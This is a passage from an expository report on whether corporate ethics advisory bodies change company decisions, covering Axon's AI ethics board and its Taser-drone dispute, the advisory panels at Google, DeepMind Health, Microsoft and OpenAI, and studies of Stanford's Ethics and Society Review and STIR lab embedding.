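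Smith accepted the advice the same day. Complex's *Taser Company Axon Isn't Down With Cops Using Facial Recognition Tech* quotes his statement that Axon would not be "commercializing face matching products on our body cameras at this time". He also said that without the board, Axon might have gone ahead before it understood what could go wrong. Sponsors rarely say that a panel changed their minds, though saying so was also good publicity for Axon.

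The technology's limits are a strong rival explanation. Axon had told the board that none of its staff were working on putting face matching into a product. Battery life alone ruled out scanning faces throughout an officer's shift, and Smith's statement cited technical limits as well as ethical ones. Axon therefore postponed something it was considering and probably could not have sold soon. The board probably contributed to this change of direction, but the company gave up little by making it.

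The promise was also narrower than the advice. The board had asked Axon not to develop face matching for body cameras or for Evidence.com, Axon's online storage for police video, but Smith's statement covered only the cameras, and only for the time being. Members later credited the board with keeping face recognition off all of Axon's products, which was more than Smith had promised.

The delay lasted almost six and a half years, until December 3, 2025, when police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition, worn by up to 50 officers. They were the first force in the world to do so, according to the Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025). The watch list had about 7,000 faces (Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*).

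A fault stopped the trial's matching for a week, and the police asked for three more weeks in January, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*. It was unclear whether they got the extension. Another company, Corsight AI, supplied the matching software. In April 2026, Kate Robertson, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, called the program probably the riskiest of its kind she had seen in Canada (Citizen Lab, *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams*, 2026).

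Axon's return to face recognition may have been consistent with the board's advice. The board had left the question open until accuracy improved and became equal across groups, and AI can change a lot in six years. But the board had also said that no place should adopt face recognition without an open, democratic process. A former chair of the board warned that the technology was advancing without enough public scrutiny or independent evaluation, according to Decoder.ca's *Edmonton Tests AI Body Cameras Amid Rising Privacy Concerns* (2025). The board had planned to revisit the subject once the technology was good enough, but it no longer existed by the time Axon thought the technology was worth testing.

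The technical obstacles are shrinking too. In October 2026, Axon announced a camera with a better battery and 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models (Axon, 2026).

### A social media tool and license plate readers

The board's influence is easier to establish for a less famous product. Axon had announced a feature for capturing web pages and social media posts as evidence. Police Magazine described the feature as a tool for both police and communities, and members of the public could send their captures to the police through a portal called Axon Citizen. Board members worried about privacy, faked videos and the safety of people who report police misconduct.

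Axon then changed the product, though two accounts of the same board report differ on how much. The Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work* says the company disconnected the feature from Axon Citizen. The summary in the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board 2020 End of Year Report* says it discontinued the feature, and the members who resigned also wrote of a withdrawal. The first version is more specific, and it would have left police able to use the tool themselves. Either way, this is better evidence of influence than the decision on face recognition, because Axon had already built and announced the feature and none of the accounts mention any cause other than the board's objection.

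License plate readers were different because Axon had decided to sell them before it asked for advice. These cameras record passing plates, usually with the time and place, and alert an officer when a plate is on a list. Early versions for patrol cars cost nearly $25,000 per vehicle. Axon planned to build a cheap reader into its dashboard cameras so a police force could have one in every car.

The *Second Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) made 15 recommendations without endorsing Axon's plan. For example, it recommended that officers check a plate by eye before stopping a car, and that Axon keep data for the shortest workable period by default, let police forces turn off immigration alerts, and never take a share of fines. The Policing Project reports that Axon later agreed to nearly all of the board's updated recommendations for the product. Axon had suggested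 several safeguards itself, so some of these may have been its own idea.

This change in Axon's conduct may have made each license plate reader less harmful, while Axon helped put readers in many more cars. The board thought falling prices would make the readers common whether or not Axon joined the market.

Members also claimed credit for promoting laws on license plate readers. In its second report, the board urgently called for regulation and listed a model statute among its future work. But the members did not name any resulting law in their resignation statement, so there is no good evidence of a change outside the company. In both of its 2019 reports, the board asked governments to intervene, which counts against the charge that company panels exist to keep regulators away.

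### The vote on Taser drones

In 2021 Axon told the board that it wanted to develop ION, a Taser that police could attach to a drone or robot. Smith had wanted something like it for years, and had described Taser drones in schools in a 2019 book (Barrett, 2022, *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings*).

Friedman and colleagues describe more than a year of work on the proposal. Some members immediately ruled out uses such as crowd control and border patrol. The board then chose the use it found most persuasive, which was responding to an armed person. A Taser reaches 25 feet at most, so officers in that situation often use a gun instead. A drone could let them use a Taser from a safe distance.

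Before voting, the board designed a pilot with all the controls it thought necessary. A person would have to decide on every shot, and the Taser would stay locked until a supervisor confirmed that firing it was within the rules. Police would need permission from their legislature and would have to publish a report on each use. Axon would have to be able to disable the weapon if a customer misused it.

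The board assumed that Axon would adopt every control, but in May 2022 it voted 8 to 4 against even this pilot. The four members in favor thought a trial in a few cities was worth the risk because there were more than a thousand fatal police shootings a year in the United States. The majority objected mainly to problems in American policing that Axon could not fix. The country has about 18,000 police agencies that vary widely in quality, many do not enforce their own rules, and officers fired by one often find work at another.

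This advice was much harder for Axon to take than the board's earlier recommendations. The company could wait for better face recognition, or add safeguards to a plate reader, and still eventually sell both products. The majority was now asking Smith to give up a favorite project until policing itself improved. In The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid's school*, Friedman said that the vote had disappointed Smith and that the drone was "one of his dreams".

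The board had not yet explained its reasons to the company when a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. The following Tuesday night, an Axon employee emailed Friedman that the company was going ahead with Taser drones and would present them as an answer to school shootings. The board had about 48 hours to respond, according to Protocol's *It scares the living daylights out of a lot of us* (2022). Friedman called an emergency meeting, but Smith announced the plan in a press release on Thursday, June 2, despite the members' pleas. The release mentioned the board's opposition about 1,200 words in.

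| | The pilot the board designed and rejected | The plan Axon announced |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Replacing guns when getting close to an armed person would endanger an officer | Stopping mass shootings |
| Operator | An officer at the scene, who could see the drone and the suspect unless that was unsafe | A remote operator relying on the school's cameras |
| Location | A few places whose legislatures had agreed | Ceilings in schools, and other public places |
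| Decision to fire | A person, after a supervisor's confirmation | A person |

Members also thought the plan would not work. School shooters often wear body armor, which Tasers cannot penetrate. A drone cannot open a classroom door, so Axon suggested cutting holes in the doors.

The board members who said Axon broke its promise to consult them have the better argument. Axon had promised a discussion whenever it considered a risky technology. The board had never evaluated drones in schools, and a discussion after the company has made up its mind isn't much of a consultation. Axon had some room to disagree, because the principles set no minimum notice. It could say that the board had two days to comment and that it was announcing an idea, not launching a product.

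### What made Axon pause?

Axon suspended the project within days. MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* dates the announcement to Monday, June 6, when the nine members published their resignation statement. Barrett dates it to Sunday, June 5, as does WIRED's *Axon's Taser-Drone Plans Prompt AI Ethics Board Resignations*, which places it before the members' statement. Either way, Smith knew that members were leaving when he made the announcement, because in it he regretted that some had "chosen to withdraw".

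Advice alone had not stopped Smith, who went ahead despite the vote and two days of pleading. Between Thursday and Sunday, Axon faced public anger and learned that it was losing most of its board. Friedman and colleagues credit the resignations, while Smith credited the public discussion with giving him a deeper appreciation of the issues. The two causes are hard to separate because the board's opposition was part of that discussion. Axon itself had posted the board's full statement condemning the plan after the first wave of criticism.

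The board therefore probably helped cause the pause, though through publicity and the loss of its members' backing rather than by persuading Smith. The pause also required little sacrifice from Axon, which Friedman thought was at least a couple of years from having anything to deploy.

Axon had ignored the majority's vote against the pilot, but the nine members who resigned included Mecole Jordan-McBride, a community organizer in Chicago who had voted for it. She told The Record that the school plan felt like an emotional response that nobody had thought through. In their statement, the nine wrote that Axon had rejected the board's advice before, but that this time it had also failed to consult them, proposed the kind of constant surveillance they had warned against for years, and seemed to many of them to be "trading on the tragedy".

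### Axon's case for going ahead

Smith told Protocol that he had gone public to bring more people into the discussion. He denied exploiting the shooting, saying there were much easier ways to make money. Danielle Citron, a law professor and one of the members who opposed him, believed that he sincerely wanted fewer people to die from gunshots.

The Markup reports that Axon later analyzed the Washington Post's records of fatal police shootings and estimated that a better handheld Taser could prevent about 40% of them. Axon also estimated that police could probably have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57%, and that the two together might prevent up to 72%. If these estimates are even partly right, refusing to run a pilot means that some people will die who could have been saved, as the four members who voted for the pilot argued.

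But Axon did not share its analysis when The Markup asked about it. Even a drone suited to the situation might have arrived late or missed. Studies of ordinary Tasers also give little reason for confidence. A literature review that Axon paid for at the board's request found only three studies that tried to measure how Tasers affect police use of force. In Chicago, force rose by 10% overall after officers got Tasers and gun use did not fall, although incidents declined after Axon changed its training materials. In a British study, force rose by 23% on shifts with Tasers, but the more aggressive officers may have volunteered for them. In the third study, in Las Vegas, officers chose Tasers over more serious force, but only in a training exercise.

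Smith also defended the board's lack of power. He said its purpose was to bring in "police-skeptical view points", and that a board with authority over the company would need more pro-police members, which would defeat that purpose. This is a reasonable argument against giving a deliberately skeptical panel a veto, but it doesn't justify giving the panel two days' notice. The board was also less one-sided than he implied. It included former police chiefs, who Smith said supported the pilot.

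### Drones and advice after the board

The pause did not last long. At an Axon conference in January 2023, Smith announced partnerships with several drone companies, and Axon told The Record that Taser drones in schools were an idea and not a product. By April Axon was describing "less-lethal robotic payloads" as a long-term opportunity. In July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots, some of which can distract people with a bang as loud as a rifle.

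That September, Axon told The Markup that it was still exploring Taser drones but had none for sale. It said interest was highest in "areas of public safety", which sounds more like the police use the board had studied than drones in school ceilings. The board's objections may have helped sideline the school plan, but a lack of customers may have too. Axon did not say whether any school district had asked for the drones.

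A shareholder, the Jubitz Family Foundation, proposed that Axon stop developing the drones altogether. In its proposal, the foundation complained that Smith would not commit to following the advice of the board's replacement either.

Axon created the replacement, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, in September 2022. An Axon executive vice president leads the council, whose members include academics, community leaders and advocates of restorative justice from the United States and Britain. Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation* calls the council independent, but says it reviews only "a limited number of early stage products per year". The old board could not review everything either, but it chose which products to concentrate on and largely set its own agenda.

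In 2023 The Markup found that Axon's website no longer had the old board's reports and had no reports or operating principles from the new council. Axon did not answer directly when The Markup asked whether the council was advising on Taser drones. The company has since published a report on the council's 2023 work. Outsiders can't tell whether Axon is keeping any promise it has made to consult the council unless they can see that promise.

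## Company AI councils that were closed, and those at work now

Google's outside AI council had less time to influence its company than Axon's board, which had four years. Google announced the council on March 26, 2019 and closed it nine days later, on April 4, before the members had met.

Google wanted the council to consider hard questions, such as how to use facial recognition, under the AI principles the company had published in June 2018. The eight members were to meet four times in 2019, and Google planned to publish a report on their discussions. Google did not offer the members any power to stop or delay a product, or promise to respond to their advice.

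The council's problems began with the choice of members. *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny*, by O'Brien and Lerman, describes the events that led to its closure. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, withdrew within days, saying it was not the right forum for him. More than 2,400 employees then signed a petition to remove Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. They said she had made anti-trans and anti-immigrant comments and did not belong on an ethics panel. Google closed the whole council without removing or defending James, explaining that the council could not work as intended "in the current environment".

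The council never gave any advice, so nobody can tell whether the advice would have been good or whether Google would have followed it. The episode is evidence about how a sponsor appoints a panel and whether people trust the result. Several experts in MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* criticized how Google had handled the appointments. Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University noted that Google had never explained how it picked the members. Ellen Pao, founder of the diversity group Project Include, thought it was a huge mistake not to tell members who their colleagues would be. Patrick Lin, who directs an ethics group at Cal Poly, pointed out that the council had only one philosopher.

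Google had a case for including James. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who had stayed on the council and calls herself a liberal, thought its political diversity made sense. US law requires federal agencies to balance the views on their committees. An agency can cite that rule when people object to a member, but Google had published no criteria, so its staff could reasonably see the appointment as a political favor.

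Some of the experts also doubted that the council could have worked even with better members. Raicu thought four meetings a year were too few to change the course of products that engineers update constantly. Jake Metcalf, of the research institute Data & Society, said companies use the word ethics both for the daily work of finding and reducing harm, which they accept, and for judging whether a product should exist at all, which terrifies them. This is close to the difference between a change of conduct and a change of direction. On his view a company council will mostly change conduct, but Google closed its council too early to test this.

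### What the protest over Project Maven achieved

Google's employees had already changed the company's direction once without a panel. In 2018 they protested Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that used Google's AI to analyze drone video. Google dropped the contract, and in June of that year it published new AI principles that included a pledge not to build AI for weapons.

The protest succeeded where advice often fails, probably because Google needed the protesters to do the work. While an outside adviser's resignation does some damage to a company's reputation, engineers who resign take skills that are hard to replace. The threat of resignation was also believable, since Liz O'Sullivan, whom O'Brien and Lerman interviewed, had left another company, Clarifai, over its work on the same project.

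In February 2025 Google rewrote its principles and removed the pledge on weapons, along with one on surveillance that violates international norms. Demis Hassabis, who leads its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. Staff pressure did change Google's direction, but the change lasted less than seven years, and the company could take back a promise to its employees as easily as one to its advisers.

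### DeepMind Health's independent reviewers

A few years before the council, another part of Google's parent company had tried a much stronger panel. DeepMind, an AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, set up a health unit in February 2016 to work with Britain's National Health Service (NHS), and invited nine outsiders to review the unit. They included the chair, Julian Huppert, a former member of Parliament, and Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal *The Lancet* (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2017).

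The reviewers were unpaid, and DeepMind gave them a budget of £50,000 a year. They spent £59,315 in the first year, according to Digital Health's *DeepMind Health told to change its public perception*. They met quarterly and published an annual report. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, Hetan Shah, then head of the Royal Statistical Society, praised DeepMind for giving the reviewers unfettered access without nondisclosure agreements. Axon's advisers, by contrast, had to sign such agreements. In Suleyman and King (2017), *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health*, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman recalled choosing people "who could be angry and critical".

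The reviewers published their first report on July 5, 2017. Two days earlier, the UK's privacy regulator had found that an arrangement between DeepMind and the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, broke the law. The trust had given DeepMind the records of 1.6 million patients for Streams, an app that alerts clinicians to kidney problems. The reviewers agreed that the original agreement lacked clarity, but they found no evidence that anyone had breached a contract or data-sharing agreement, according to IT Pro's *Review agrees that DeepMind-NHS deal "lacked clarity"*. They also considered the NHS ultimately responsible for any breach of the law.

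The two findings are compatible because the regulator was applying privacy law, and a company can comply with an agreement that is itself unlawful. But the regulator's finding was much more critical of the project and had legal force. It is also a strong rival explanation for anything DeepMind changed that summer.

One recommendation shows how easily a company's agreement with reviewers can be mistaken for their influence on it. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to adopt a strategy for engaging the public. Two days earlier, DeepMind (2017) had announced that it already had a strategy for engaging patients and the public, and had held its first big open event in September 2016. The reviewers may have thought this strategy inadequate, but DeepMind could accept much of their advice without changing its plans.

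The reviewers could examine technical systems and question staff, but Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren't clear how it uses health data* reported that they did not seem entirely sure how the company applied AI to patients' records. Nine unpaid people who meet four times a year will struggle with such a question unless they can hire somebody to investigate it. They did get some specialist help. The second report, by the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018), included an outside firm's review of how well Streams suited its users.

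In that report, the reviewers asked how DeepMind Health meant to make money. They wanted the company to be more open about its business model (Digital Health, *Deepmind Health should be 'more transparent about business model'*, 2018). Huppert wrote that "good enough" was not good enough for a company so close to the NHS (BloombergQuint, *Alphabet's DeepMind Should Clarify Profit Model, Panel Says*, 2018). DeepMind thanked the reviewers for their challenges (King, *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, 2018).

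Five months later, the company reorganized the unit and the panel ended. On November 13, *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) announced that the Streams team would join Google. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the panel had suited a British organization and was "unlikely to be the right structure" for a global one.

That is a reasonable argument for redesigning the panel, since nine people chosen for their knowledge of Britain might know little about hospitals in India. It does not explain why the company ended the panel before it had a replacement. Techzine, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company and the reviewers had disagreed about the reviewers' access to information, whether their recommendations were binding, and how independent DeepMind was of Google. If so, the reviewers had less access than Shah had believed.

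These reviewers had more freedom to criticize their sponsor in public than any other company panel discussed here. They probably made DeepMind Health easier for outsiders to judge. But there is no good evidence that they changed the program's direction, and they had no say in its largest change, the move to Google.

### Microsoft's review of sensitive uses

Microsoft relies on its own staff to review AI projects. Employees must submit a planned use of AI for extra review if it could deny people an important service, injure them or threaten their human rights. The reviewers can see a project before it reaches customers, but they work for the company that wants to sell it.

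Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft researcher who helped set up the company's AI ethics committee, said in April 2018 that Microsoft had given up significant sales because of the committee and had written limits on use into other contracts. A year later Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a conference at Stanford that the company had declined to supply face recognition to a California police force, which wanted to scan the face of everyone its officers pulled over. He said it had also refused to put the technology on cameras across the capital of a country that was not free, but had agreed to supply a prison, where it thought the risks were more limited.

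The review also changed a product. Custom Neural Voice can make a synthetic voice that sounds almost exactly like a real person. It can help people who are losing the ability to speak, but it can also be used for impersonation. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, wrote in 2022 that after a sensitive-uses review the company restricted which customers could use the service and defined the acceptable uses in advance. Microsoft kept selling the product, so this was a change of conduct.

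A refused sale is better evidence than a published principle because it costs the company money. But all these accounts come from Microsoft, which chose which cases to describe and did not name the customers. The company was also calling for government regulation of AI at the time, and refusing some customers made that position more believable. Smith might have refused the police force even without a formal review. To settle this, Microsoft would need to release the reviewers' recommendation and the sales team's earlier plans.

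### OpenAI's well-being council and "adult mode"

OpenAI introduced its council on October 14, 2025. *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes researchers on mental health, child development and technology who would advise the company, ask questions and help define healthy ways of using AI. OpenAI promised them regular check-ins and recurring meetings, and added, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". The council started with eight members, but by June 2026 OpenAI's page listed six and did not mention the other two.

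Some members had already advised OpenAI informally on parental controls for ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, they helped it decide which controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager seemed to be in distress, and their comments made the messages more caring. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* also credits the council with informing a 2026 safety feature, along with more than 260 physicians and several outside organizations. These are plausible changes of conduct, but they are also improvements that OpenAI wanted to make.

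Sexual content was a much harder test. Within hours of OpenAI introducing the council, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. He had not warned his employees, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation. The company planned to release the feature in December, then postponed it to early 2026.

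In January OpenAI briefed the council on what it called adult mode. The members objected unanimously. They expected some users to become emotionally dependent on the chatbot, and they thought minors would get around the age check. One member, thinking of users who had died by suicide after growing attached to ChatGPT, warned of a "sexy suicide coach". But OpenAI had already told the council that it intended to go ahead despite the members' concerns.

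The worry about minors was well founded. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reported that the software OpenAI planned to use to estimate users' ages had at one point mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. Around 100 million teenagers use ChatGPT each week, so that rate would let through roughly 12 million. OpenAI answered that its software met industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof.

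OpenAI kept working on adult mode after the January meeting. In early March it postponed the launch, saying that other work mattered to more users, but it still defended the idea of treating adults like adults (Futurism's *Details Emerge About OpenAI's Adult Mode*). Later that month it shelved the feature indefinitely, and a spokesperson confirmed that it was "on hold" (Business Today's *OpenAI shelves erotic chatbot plans indefinitely amid safety fears, investor pushback*, 2026). Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that in September the feature still had no launch date and ChatGPT still refused requests for erotica.

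### Did the council stop adult mode?

OpenAI changed direction by postponing a product it had announced and was building. The objection came before the postponement, so it could have contributed to the decision, but at least four other causes would also explain it.

The first reason OpenAI shelved erotic ChatGPT was that models trained on sexual material also produced scenes of bestiality and incest that were hard to filter out, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Another was opposition from investors, some of whom asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". The company also faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and had just told investors that these were among its main business risks.

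Employees also objected, some on the same grounds as the council. Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy, criticized the plan internally, and OpenAI later dismissed her. The company says the dismissal was unrelated to her objections, and she disputes the reason it gave (TechRadar's *Sam Altman claims ChatGPT's adult mode will be able to safely relax*).

The timing also points to business reasons. In the same week, OpenAI closed its video app, Sora. It was also scaling back shopping inside ChatGPT. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) interpreted all three decisions as part of a turn toward business customers before an initial public offering. Gus Hurwitz, of the University of Pennsylvania's law school, told Axios that he would look at the retreat first as "simply a pure business decision". If he is right, OpenAI would probably have retreated from adult mode even without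 the council.

There are two reasons to give the council some credit anyway. First, OpenAI said it would study the long-term effects of explicit chats and emotional attachments before deciding on the feature. Emotional dependence was the council's main objection, though employees had raised similar worries. Second, the Journal published the council's views between the March postponement and the decision to shelve the feature. Reports that OpenAI's own experts had unanimously opposed the feature, one of them in such memorable words, must have made it harder to justify to cautious investors.

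The council therefore probably contributed to the postponement, more through publicity than persuasion. OpenAI carried on in January, when the council had only its arguments. The public learned of the objection from the Journal, and if nobody had talked to the newspaper, OpenAI would seem to have simply changed its priorities.

### The departure of OpenAI's only ethicist

OpenAI also employed an ethicist, Chloé Bakalar, who joined in August 2025 after six years at Meta and left in July 2026 without a public announcement. The Financial Times reported her departure the next month in *OpenAI's head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*. A person familiar with her role said that she had worked on ethical approaches to developing models, how people interact with AI, and the debate over machine consciousness. The same person said that she was OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist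 and had not been replaced.

OpenAI thanked Bakalar and replied that "AI ethics doesn't live with one owner or team" at the company, and that several research teams consider ethics as they build models. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI's Only Ethicist Reportedly Left Last Month. She Wasn't Replaced*, asked OpenAI to confirm that it now had no ethicist and got the same statement. The claim that it has none rests on one anonymous source, but OpenAI did not deny it in either reply.

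Bakalar herself had recently told a conference that ethics is everyone's responsibility and that no AI developer should have just one person as its "moral centre". This partly supports OpenAI's position. Colleagues may consult a lone ethicist too late, and engineers make many decisions that she will never hear about.

Even if ethics is everybody's job, a company may still need an ethicist. Without one, nobody in particular has to notice when a team skips ethics, and nobody has time to study questions, such as machine consciousness, that no product team needs to answer this quarter. Neither Bakalar nor OpenAI has given a reason for her departure, so it is not evidence that the company ignored her. But OpenAI now has one fewer person whose main job is ethics.

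### Access, publication and the power to delay

| Body | Access | Publication | Power to delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's council, 2019 | None, since it never met | Google planned one report | None stated |
| DeepMind Health's reviewers, 2016–2018 | Staff and technical systems, though the two sides came to disagree about information | Two annual reports | None |
| Microsoft's sensitive-uses review | Employees see projects before release | Executives describe selected cases | Some, as part of the company's own approval process |
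| OpenAI's well-being council, since 2025 | Briefings and meetings with the teams it advises | Its objection to adult mode came out through the press | None |

None of these bodies combines broad access to the work, freedom to publish what it finds, and power to delay a project. DeepMind's reviewers could see a great deal and publish it, but they could not delay anything. Microsoft's reviewers are best placed to stop a bad project early, but outsiders have the least independent information about how they use that position.

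The safety and security committee of OpenAI's board of directors has the final say on whether the company releases new models, according to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, leads the committee, and in September 2026 Paul Christiano, a researcher who has warned that people could lose control of AI, was about to join. OpenAI therefore accepts that a body including outside experts can hold up a product, but it gave that power to directors, who help govern the organization, rather than to the psychologists and doctors on its well-being council.

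### Why companies keep the advice non-binding

The companies' main argument is that they are responsible for their products. OpenAI, not its advisers, has to answer for ChatGPT in court, so it wants to make the decisions itself. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, told O'Brien and Lerman that deciding which ethical suggestions to adopt is ultimately a chief executive's job. He considered such boards a positive step but thought their value depended on what companies did with the advice.

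A second argument, which Axon's chief executive also made, is that advisers without power can be more critical. DeepMind picked reviewers because they were willing to get angry, and it might have picked gentler ones if they could have canceled a product. A veto would also change the work, because members who can stop a launch have to weigh revenue, competitors and the users who want the product. A child psychologist may have no special insight into these.

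Critics think a council's other features hardly matter if it has no power. O'Sullivan said that companies whose boards cannot restrain them seem to be "doing it for the press of it all". Sam Gregory of Witness, a human rights group, told MIT Technology Review that Google's council should have had the authority to say no to projects.

The responsibility argument is a good reason not to give advisers the final decision, but it does little to justify ignoring them until the decision is made, which is roughly what happened with adult mode. OpenAI could have briefed the council before Altman's announcement, waited for its answer and published its reasons for disagreeing, and it would still have been responsible for the result. This would have caused some embarrassment and some delay, but the delay would have mattered little, since OpenAI still had no launch date for the product nearly eleven months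 after announcing it.

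## Studies that measured the effect of ethics review on research design

Case histories like that of OpenAI's adult mode usually leave several possible causes that can't be separated. A few researchers have followed a group of projects through ethics review and recorded what changed. They studied a funding program at Stanford University, laboratories in several countries and a large AI conference. None assigned projects to ethics review at random, so their results are stronger evidence that projects changed than of why they changed.

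### Stanford's review before funding

In 2020 Stanford began to require an Ethics and Society Review for grants from its Institute for Human-Centered AI. Much AI research has no human participants for an institutional review board to protect, so harm to society at large often went unexamined. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe how the review works:

1. Applicants attach a statement of a page or more to their proposal. They name the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and explain which design decisions will reduce them.
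2. The institute chooses the proposals it would like to fund on their scientific merit and sends these to the review panel.
3. At least two professors read each proposal, one from a related field and one from a different field. They write comments and score their concern from 1 to 5.
4. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals and decides which researchers must respond.
5. Those researchers answer in writing or talk to one of the panel's chairs, sometimes more than once.
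6. The panel makes its recommendation, and the institute releases the money.

The institute can overrule the panel, but researchers get no money until the process is complete. The statement is meant to include design decisions because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely. Other funders ask for less. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that these funders' criteria mostly refer to public benefit, which gives applicants little reason to mention harm.

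In its first year the panel reviewed six large proposals and 35 smaller ones, called seed grants. It sent back all six large proposals and ten of the seed grants (29%), and eventually supported all 41. One large project planned to build AI tutors, and the panel asked whether schools would use them to replace teachers. The researchers then committed to designing the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present.

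Researchers from 23 of the 35 seed projects answered a survey, and 58% said the review had influenced their design. The share for all 35 projects could be anywhere from about 40% to about 70%, depending on how researchers from the other 12 would have answered. Among researchers whose proposals the panel had sent back, the share was only a little higher, at 67%, so most of the effect may have come from writing the statement and reading the first comments. One engineering researcher described spending two hours thinking of bad uses for the team's technology to avoid being embarrassed in front of the panel.

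The interviews are more informative. Only four of the 16 researchers could name something concrete that they had changed. One, who was studying well-being in buildings, said the team "might flip our whole research approach" to focus on privacy, which would be a change of direction if the team went through with it. Another changed how the project worked with local experts. Six others expected the review to shape their projects but were too early in their work to say how, and five reported no change. The remaining researcher had already collected the data that the panel was concerned about.

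The study's main weakness is that it had no comparison group and no record of what researchers would have done without the review. A few researchers had applied to the program because they liked the idea of the review. The people who created the review also wrote the evaluation, though they had outsiders do the interviews.

The survey also found that 73% of researchers thought the review made public criticism of their project less likely, including everyone whose proposal the panel had sent back. All the researchers said they would go through the review again, but this is weak evidence of its effect, because they could value protection from criticism even if their project had not improved.

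By November 2024, the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million. Stanford HAI (2024) gave these figures to the US National Science Foundation and urged it to ask applicants about possible harms too. In one case Stanford HAI described, a team was developing software to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. Examples in the panel's template led the team to realize that somebody could use the software to design poisons. The researchers promised to monitor its use, consulted policymakers and companies, and came back to the panel for more help. The panel then began work on guidance about the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

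This is a plausible case of influence, but the people who run the review chose it. They also counted the risks that came up, and bias was the most common, in 80% of projects, but this doesn't measure how many designs changed. *Vulnerability in research ethics* calls the review a success and recommends that funders require ethical reflection, but a university can run a review smoothly without changing much research.

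### Social scientists in the laboratory

Socio-Technical Integration Research, or STIR, puts a social scientist or humanist in a laboratory, usually for about 12 weeks. Erik Fisher of Arizona State University developed the method. The visitor doesn't review a finished plan, but regularly discusses the researchers' decisions with them using four headings:

- **Opportunity:** what do you have to decide?
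- **Considerations:** what matters to the decision?
- **Alternatives:** what else could you do?
- **Outcomes:** what will you probably choose, and what could follow from it?

Questions to researchers usually begin with technical matters. In *What happens in the Lab*, Schuurbiers (2011) asked researchers whether they would repeat a test or include outliers in a graph, and eventually whether their research benefited society and whether it should.

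Schuurbiers studied eight doctoral students in molecular biology, half in Delft, the Netherlands, and half in Tempe, Arizona. He worked closely with four and, for comparison, only interviewed the other four at the beginning and end. The design was promising, but the article does not report whether the first four changed more than the others.

The clearest change came after Schuurbiers told one group that its members were opening cupboards while wearing gloves that might have a toxic chemical on them. This led to an argument about safety rules, including one on lab coats that nobody seemed to follow. Within days, several people were wearing their coats. One wrote that he had been meaning to wear his, remembered the talk, and put it on when he saw a colleague wearing one. Schuurbiers probably caused the change, given its timing and this account, but it only brought the laboratory closer to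 its existing rules.

Another student had decided to put a mouse gene instead of a human gene into a microbe, partly because using human DNA bothered him. He had not mentioned this to his supervisors, and it came out only when Schuurbiers asked about the decision. The student had made this choice before the visitor asked about it, so crediting visitors with every ethical decision they record would exaggerate their influence.

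Schuurbiers's work was part of a larger project in which ten doctoral students each studied two similar laboratories, usually in different countries. Fisher and Guston describe the results in *STIR* (2012). Both laboratories in each pair had a visitor, so comparing them can show whether the method works in different places, but not what would have happened without it.

One of the project's best examples concerns nanomaterials, which consist of extremely small particles. A visitor talked to an environmental engineer about how the laboratory disposed of them. The engineer called the conversation a waste of time and dismissed the idea that the public might be concerned. But soon afterward, he stopped putting nanomaterials in the city's trash and called a meeting about whether to treat them as hazardous waste, though the group could not decide. This is good evidence because his initial hostility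 shows that he was not trying to please the visitor.

A second example is weaker. A researcher was testing whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stick to plates. After discussing alternatives with a visitor, he switched from studying the wet part of the cycle to the dry part, which revealed much more. But the wet tests had found nothing, so he might well have tried the dry part anyway.

A year and a half after Schuurbiers left, the director of his second laboratory said that only some of the new habits had lasted. The director thought these were the ones that fitted a student's own reasons for doing the research.

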